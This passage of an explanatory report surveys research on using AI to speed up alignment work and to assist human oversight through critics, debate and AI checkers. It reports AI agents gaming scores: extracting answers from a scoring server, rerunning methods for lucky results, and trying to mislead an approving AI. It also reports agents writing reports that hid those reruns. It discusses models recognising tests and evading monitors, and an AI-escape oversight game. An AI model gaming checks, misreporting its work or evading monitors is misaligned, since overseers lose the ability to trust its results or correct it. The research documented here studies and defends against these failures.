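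Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare the two kinds of research directly by testing AI on tasks from both and asking both groups of staff how much it helps them. A company could add METR's questions about value to an ordinary staff survey and report its alignment researchers' answers separately. All staff would probably give answers that are too high, but a large difference between the groups would still be informative. Randomised trials would provide better evidence, but they would cost much more and have the same problem of people refusing to work without AI.

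An alignment index that rises as models become safer is much harder to build. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is difficult to tell whether safety has improved when a system hides its misbehaviour. METR's researchers reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the test looks fake. Rising scores on alignment tests could therefore mean that models are becoming safer or that they are getting better at recognising the tests.

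In the meantime, the bottleneck formula suggests looking at how much of the work can't yet be left to AI. Suppose a third of alignment research is deciding whether results are sound, and people can't yet trust AI with that part. Alignment research could then go at most three times as fast, however fast AI does the rest. The limit may be looser for capabilities researchers, because they can use benchmarks for some of their checking. The one-third figure is invented, but a time-use study of alignment researchers could measure the real share.

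METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion, so there is no independent figure even for how much of that computing power goes to safety.

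## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole, but Anthropic has tested whether agents can do parts of it on their own. In an experiment published in April 2026, agents looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded from it, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that automated research was "already practical" on problems with a gradable outcome. In a second experiment, from August, agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic's researchers were more cautious this time, writing that automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term". Neither claim has a date, and both are narrower than OpenAI's hope that automated research could help "solve alignment". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team until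 2024, co-wrote the April study.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong supervision, which the Superalignment team introduced in 2023, uses two AI models to simulate people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A small model takes the human's role and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels. The larger model may copy the small model's mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to outperform the small model.

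The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Suppose that the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers, and that the models have these invented accuracies:

- The weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time.
- The strong student is right 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels.
- The same student is right 65 percent of the time after training on the teacher's labels.

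The gap is 20 points, and the student has recovered 5 of them:

PGR = (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.25

A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. The researchers need the correct labels to calculate this score, so they have them from the start but keep them hidden.

### Nine agents and $18,000

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chatbot task. Their best PGR was 0.23.

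They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a place to store code, and a server that scored the predictions it submitted. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. On the invented scale above, the humans' method would get 64.6 percent of the answers right and the agents' method 79.4 percent, with 80 percent the most anyone could expect.

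Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The humans were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the humans' code.

Human guidance still affected the agents' result. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still got almost three times the human score. More detailed instructions backfired. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow went straight from a plan to a full experiment, while agents without one often ran a small, quick test first.

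Most of the resulting methods are easy enough to understand. One that scored 0.75 tries to find the labels the teacher probably got right. It uses the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples, checks whether the teacher gave them the same label, and trains the student on the half of the data that looks most consistent. Understanding and checking such methods took Wen and colleagues far less time than thinking of them would have. They don't expect this to last, because agents that pursue only a score may eventually produce methods that people can't follow.

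### Mathematics, coding and a real product

A method can work on one dataset by exploiting its quirks, so the researchers also tested two of the agents' best chat methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. Anthropic reported that the top method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and that the coding score was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

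Anthropic also tried one method in its own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical write-up says it was one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model. The researchers suspected that they were partly to blame, because they had asked the production model for its preferences in only one simple way and the resulting signal was too weak to correct any labels. This single trial is weak evidence that the approach fails on commercial models, but it is the April study's only evidence about whether the approach works on them.

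### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best.

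In the cleverest trick, agents used the scoring server to find correct answers. An agent submitted its predictions, then changed one and submitted them all again. If the score went up, the new prediction was correct. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reported detecting and disqualifying the entries that involved cheating.

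Even without cheating, the score of 0.97 is probably a little too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they chose their methods using the same examples that produced the final score. The results for mathematics and coding are better evidence, because the agents developed those methods on chat data alone.

Testing on unfamiliar data doesn't catch every trick either. For mathematics and coding, the researchers set aside problems harder than those in the training data. Some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder problems, presumably because these contained the same patterns.

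### Ten failures that someone can already measure

The April experiment used a stand-in for a future problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addresses ten faults that models have today: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, hiding uncertainty, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success), following instructions hidden in data, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

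Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using a small open model. Each agent read a survey of published research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another AI compared the paper with the code and enforced rules against using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. This time agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't extract the answers one at a time.

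The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a method that raises a model from 40 percent to 70 closes 30 of the 60 missing points, so it scores 50 percent. The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a method does badly on any one benchmark. A method that scores 80 percent on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third gets 32 percent overall, whereas the ordinary average would be 55. They rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

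The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. The researchers then ran three tests that the agents had not been trying to pass:

- A held-out benchmark, which nobody had mentioned to the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- Petri, an open-source tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The agents' methods did better than no training on almost every failure.
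- Larger models. The researchers applied each method to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement carried over.

An untrained model is easy to beat, and a model 4.7 times the size of a small one is still far smaller than the leading commercial models. But lucky scores and leaked test questions can't easily explain improvements on all ten failures in a test the agents didn't know about. Using several benchmarks also seems to have mattered, because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

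When Anthropic first published the study, it said in the title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later paper omits that word and adds "well-characterized", which is a fairer description.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and they had up to eight hours to develop a method. The team implemented 30 of their ideas, covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

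This comparison is weak, mainly because the humans could not see their results and try again, which is most of what this kind of research involves. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and avoided harming the model's general abilities. Many of the agents' methods also failed that check, but the agents learned from those results and submitted something else.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150, which makes it too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every method from either side really closes 50 percent of the gap, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 150 measurements will then typically be about 63 percent. The best of four, which is roughly how many human ideas there were for each failure, will be about 55 percent. The agents would appear to win by 8 points without being any better. (The real human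 scores were less noisy than this, since the team trained three models for each idea.)

The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20 percent on average. But the agents' average counts only the best method from each run, whereas the human average includes the ideas that failed. Anthropic also wrote that the agents' best method was 20 percent better than the best human one. If so, the best human idea closed about 65 or 70 percent of the gap, depending on whether Anthropic meant percentage points, which is impressive for a first attempt without any feedback.

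Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents' use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers, so this arrangement could be worthwhile even if an agent's average idea were much worse than a person's.

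Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This is weak evidence that agents need no human guidance, because both groups had read the same survey of human research, and the agents relied heavily on such work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique. When the team removed the survey from one run, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent. This was only a single run, but the result fits the simpler explanation that a few hours of human advice adds little to years of published human research.

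### Cheating in August

After the August runs, a monitor that also used Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed all 1,601 attempts. It flagged 39, or 2.4 percent, as cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the AI that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 had ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed.

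The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, so the true share could be higher. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it said that this might not be true of future models. Pachocki has already reported that the same safeguard is getting weaker at OpenAI.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

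Anthropic also tried a small version of the Superalignment team's plan to have AI align its more capable successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65 percent in a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

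The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic called it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison is too generous to the agent, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the normal procedure has to address much more than these ten failures. The early model had also already received some training on alignment-related data. Even so, a weaker model made a stronger one behave better on the measures Anthropic used, which is more encouraging than the half-point gain in April.

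### Research without a score to raise

In both experiments, someone had already decided what counted as success and built a way to measure it, which is a large part of research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that were not yet public. One was how to control the persona a language model adopts. It came partly from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, so it was close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing power for experiments. The human researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

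They gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the best human ideas in Anthropic's August experiment, so a weaker model can't explain the difference in results.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human researchers' early ideas. But they tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, abandoned them when the results were disappointing, and moved on to less interesting ideas. On the persona question, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

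The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the points the human graders raised later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on the reviewers' verdicts, and open-ended research would become more like the kind agents are good at. This study can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

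Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Repeating one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude or the software around it. The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, perhaps partly because they had no single score to raise.

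Epoch AI ran a test that falls between the two kinds of task, because it had a score but the agents needed a new idea to do well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to match a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the technique, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain once Epoch allowed for its slower training, or 35 percent on a generous reading. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

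Both models also wrote misleading reports. They had repeated nearly identical training runs to get higher scores by chance, which was also the most common trick in Anthropic's August study. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Someone who delegates research to such agents has to check every result, which uses up part of the time the agents save.

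Epoch's test was harsh on the agents in one respect, because it compared them with a human technique chosen for having worked. It had no comparison group of human researchers with the same budget, so it couldn't show how often people would have matched that technique. Fable 5's result is also hard to interpret because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. But two newer models that appeared to know the human technique from their training still did not match its results, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

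*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents on long AI research tasks, may help explain why the results differ so much. It found a gap of 0.237 between the strongest and weakest models when it averaged three attempts by each, but only 0.122 when it counted each model's best attempt. An unreliable agent can therefore be quite useful if there is an easy and trustworthy way to pick out its best work. Anthropic's agents had such a method, but the agents writing papers for Kirgis and colleagues did not.

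### From a higher score to faster alignment research

In April, Anthropic concluded that Claude "can meaningfully increase the rate of experimentation and exploration in alignment research". That seems right, since nine agents can run far more experiments than two people. Whether this speeds up alignment research depends on several other claims about feasibility, and the evidence for them varies widely.

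| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents can do the engineering for a research project lasting several days | Strong, from both measurable and open-ended tasks |
| Agents can reduce a known failure in a small model | Strong, including on tests the agents never saw |
| Their methods work on a company's newest models | Mixed: no significant gain in April, a good audit score in August |
| Agents can answer open-ended research questions | Mostly negative, from a few tests with models of mid-2026 |
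| Agents can find failures that nobody has a test for | None from these experiments |
| Agents speed up alignment research as a whole | None from these experiments |

The last claim lacks a measurement of human time, since neither of Anthropic's experiments reported how long people spent building the environment, validating benchmarks and blocking tricks. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs four weeks to build and validate a test for some failure, three weeks to find a fix, and three weeks to check that the fix works elsewhere. If agents find the fix in half a week, the project takes 7.5 weeks instead of ten, which is about 1.3 times as fast. Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations will become the main bottleneck. If agents learn to help with that too, the speed-up could be much larger.

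A better score also has to mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive the further large-scale training on other tasks that commercial models go through. They checked only a few abilities for damage, so they could have missed harm to others. A method might also teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. In their experiments on larger models, the researchers rejected methods that made models more aware of being tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on being able to measure that awareness.

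Each attempt needed only half an hour of training, so one GPU could run up to 48 attempts a day. Some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. If each attempt took three days, the same GPU could test about ten a month. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They also point out that agents have no benchmark to work on when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. These failures may well matter most in a much more capable system.

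The case for optimism is that alignment may not need AI to do much open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI research in general might speed up without it. Wen and colleagues justify the work by arguing that if agents took over the well-defined problems, human researchers would have more time for the vague ones. People could also make some of the vague problems measurable, which would help as long as the measure captured what mattered about the problem. The April agents showed how quickly a poor measure goes wrong.

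Anthropic also has a more ambitious plan, which is why it chose weak-to-strong supervision for its first experiment. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, people could use it to train agents to judge research that people judge badly, which would allow progress on problems that can't be measured. The April results don't yet support this. The best method recovered less than half of the gap in coding, and there is no result for it on a production model. Calculating the score also requires correct labels, which nobody has for hard-to-supervise tasks, so a method that scored 0.97 on chatbot answers could do much worse at judging alignment research without anyone noticing.

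## AI assistance for human oversight

Anthropic's agents did best on tasks where their work could be scored against known correct answers. For work that nobody can score, developers promise that AI critics, debaters and reviewers will let people supervise what they could not judge alone. OpenAI's Superalignment plan relied on such help, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing model-written criticisms to human raters.

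For the promise to come true, four things have to hold:

- The assistant finds real flaws.
- People judge the work better with its help.
- Their better judgement improves how developers train models or decide which to release.
- All of this remains true as models grow stronger.

### How critique and debate work

In critique, one model does a task, another model lists problems with the result, and a person reads both before judging the result. This is meant to help because checking a reported problem is usually easier than finding one.

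*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This looks right, and a busy reviewer might approve it, but OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, detected that someone could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name or by using a link that redirects to a file elsewhere.

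The reviewer can now test a specific claim instead of searching the whole program. The objection is correct because the path "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open that file even though it is in a different folder. CriticGPT also suggested a standard Python function that compares whole folder names. That function fixes the naming problem but doesn't follow links, so a reviewer who adopted the suggestion unchanged could leave half of the fault in place.

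In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. One debater might argue that the function is safe because it works out the full path before checking it. The other would reply with the "/safedir-old" path. If the first debater denies that the function accepts this path, the judge can settle this by comparing eight characters, without knowing anything about file security. But if the first debater says the server has no such folder, the judge needs a fact from outside the debate. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

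### Finding real flaws

In an early test of AI critics, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a text, and showed some of them eight criticisms from a model (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). People who saw the criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws.

A longer list of criticisms could contain more bad ones, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 45 percent of the time with AI help and 27 percent of the time without it. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71 percent of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73 percent when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

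McAleese and colleagues moved on to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and rate criticisms of the altered code. They then trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that would get high ratings. It caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time.

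CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They helped mainly by removing its mistakes, which left fewer false claims.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without a critic, second reviewers did this for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison seems to overstate how much the critic helps, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had criticized, which were probably worse than average.

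Strong evidence shows that AI critics find real flaws, at least in summaries and short programs, and today's models are much better at coding than CriticGPT was. It is less clear whether a critic reports everything it could. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models recognised a bad answer with how well they explained what was wrong with it, and found no clear sign that explanation was catching up as models got larger. This gap matters because a reviewer can do little with a warning that doesn't explain the problem.

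### Judging better with help

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story and argued for different answers. The judges could not read the story, but they saw quotations from it, and a program confirmed which ones were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

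With a single AI adviser, human judges were right 78 percent of the time. The researchers had the adviser argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, to imitate a model that might be dishonest. In further tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, because training a model to win a judge's approval tends to make it more persuasive.

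The debates' success depended on the checked quotations. Without them, a debater could have made up a different story and the judge would not have known. The judges' only disadvantage was that they could not read the text, and they would have had little use for a debate if they could. Someone reviewing alignment research, however, may have every file and still not understand it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate between AI models helps a weaker judge oversee them. They used nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics and logic, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser on all nine sets. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

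When the adviser argued for the answer it would have given itself, the judge was about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with the weaker model of each pair as judge. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and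 further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

Newer studies with human judges used topics on which people may already hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate, and that those who already held mainstream views improved the most. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

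| What human judges assessed | Change in accuracy with one adviser | Change in accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories they could not read | +18 points | +28 points |
| Claims about COVID-19 | −1.3 points | +6.9 points |
| Little-known science and technology | −2.5 points (not significant) | +16.3 points |

The last gain, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent accuracy, is less impressive than it looks because random guessing would give 50 percent. The people who read debates had also started ten points below those who had an adviser, so part of their improvement may have been chance. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right three-quarters of the time, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

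It is unclear whether AI could replace the human judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but made no significant difference to several other models and sharply reduced the accuracy of one small one. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for real people.

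People seem to judge better after a debate, most clearly when it gives them checked facts they didn't have. There is much less evidence that debate helps them follow reasoning too difficult for them.

### Accepting the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it properly. Some radiologists seem to have done this when mammogram software left a tumour unmarked. CriticGPT's users may have had a similar problem. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, which could mean that CriticGPT had missed little or that they had stopped looking for errors it missed.

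*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared how well people and an AI checker judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. People were right 75.1 percent of the time and the AI 87.7 percent. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the AI was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

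The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the 280 sentences. People who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. As people gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards an answer made them worse.

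This arrangement also leaves most sentences without a human check. These are the sentences where the AI was more confident, and Jain and colleagues' figures imply that it was right about 92 percent of the time on them. The unchecked sentences would contain roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors.

Another risk is that reviewers who read the same AI criticism may stop disagreeing. In a very small experiment reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read one AI's critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores prove very little, but the risk matters because a laboratory that asks several people to review a model does so partly to learn where they disagree.

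Google DeepMind's safety plan warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. The experiments suggest that showing reviewers the evidence without the AI's verdict is a partial remedy.

### From better judgement to better models

McAleese and colleagues assumed that if reviewers caught more bugs, developers could use their ratings to train a better model. Testing this would have meant training models with and without the critic's help, which they considered too expensive. They also said the assumption might be wrong, because a critic can remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own, and training could then make the model worse.

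Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as the judge, approved its answer. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

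Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the 4.7-point gap.

Accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, which is the more useful result. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

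But training did not make the critic honest. It often conceded early on that an answer was right, but rarely did later. Before the researchers limited the length of its criticisms, it won almost every time. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Another group's similar experiment that year also raised accuracy, but its critic increasingly misled the judge.

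This is good evidence that criticism can improve training, but it comes from mathematics, where every answer was either right or wrong, and no people took part. Kenton and colleagues list subjective and hard-to-check tasks among the open questions, and developers most need help with those tasks.

There is even less evidence that AI reviewers lead to better decisions about releasing models, though developers do use them. Transformer reports that by late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using models to monitor other models' written reasoning and spot attempted misuse, and Anthropic had built agents that carry out open-ended investigations of new models.

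Published error rates for AI reviewers and monitors are scarce. Anthropic has estimated how many past bugs its automated code review would have caught, but the estimate doesn't cover false alarms. Newer models are also sometimes better at evading monitors, so an error rate measured on one model may understate the rate for the next. No developer seems to have published a comparison of its release decisions with and without AI reviewers.

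### When the gap widens

Oversight gets harder as a model's work improves, because the remaining flaws are more subtle. But a more capable model can also be better at finding flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that their ability to criticise their own work improved even faster. The pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as sorting words, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it would always hold.

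Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and model widens. They treated oversight as a contest and used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has about a 9 percent chance. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each of four games, because general ability helps more in some games than in others. They then used the fitted ratings to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model whose general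 rating was 400 points higher.

| Game | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting deliberately hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so debate's 51.7 percent success rate means the judge adds almost nothing, even though the rate is far higher than the others. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

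These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Whether stages help depends on whether the game favours the overseer. Suppose that an overseer and a model of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that 400 general points are worth 400 points in the game. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24 percent of the time each, and both have to succeed:

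0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.06

The extra step makes success less likely. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50 percent of the time, while two smaller steps succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together. A third step would lower the total to 56 percent. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but if one overseer misses a fault, the next may well miss it too.

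The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from early 2025 models that were following instructions to play a role, and the faults in the code were often obvious to people. Stronger models did better at the coding game mainly because their altered programs worked more often, not because the faults were harder to spot.

In the debate game, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters, which is what a developer would want. In the coding game, extra ability helped the model hiding faults more than the one looking for them. A developer could check which side benefits more in its own review process before trusting that process with a stronger model.

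Kenton and colleagues' training experiment is also somewhat encouraging. When they deliberately weakened the judge, letting the model reply to its critic almost made up for the lost accuracy. However, human judges don't improve as fast as AI judges, which a developer can replace with better ones in each generation. Of the four claims, the claim that assistance will keep working as models grow stronger has the least support, particularly when the judge is a person.

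### Is beating unaided people enough?

Defenders of AI assistance reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. People already approve flawed work, so help is worthwhile if they make fewer mistakes with it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a critic can be useful even when some of its criticisms are wrong, as long as there aren't so many wrong ones that they waste the reviewer's time. McAleese and colleagues argue that typical people can no longer reliably evaluate models' answers without help.

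This standard is fair if a developer is going to use a model anyway, and AI assistance meets it in most of the experiments with people. It is too low if the developer treats the assistance as a reason to do something riskier. In Saunders and colleagues' test with hidden flaws, reviewers missed 73 percent without help and 55 percent with it. Suppose a company's AI makes 100 such flaws a month. Reviewers would miss 73 without help and 55 with it. If the improvement reassures the company so much that it gives the AI twice as much work, reviewers with help would miss 110, which is more than the 73 they originally missed without it.

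Unaided people are also becoming easier to outperform. On Gemini's sentences, the AI alone was 12.6 points more accurate than people alone, so Google DeepMind could have met the defenders' standard by removing people. The company got better results by having people judge the sentences on which the AI was unsure. This works only while a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which nobody can assume of a model that might be trying to deceive its overseers.

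## The plan to hand alignment research to AI in stages

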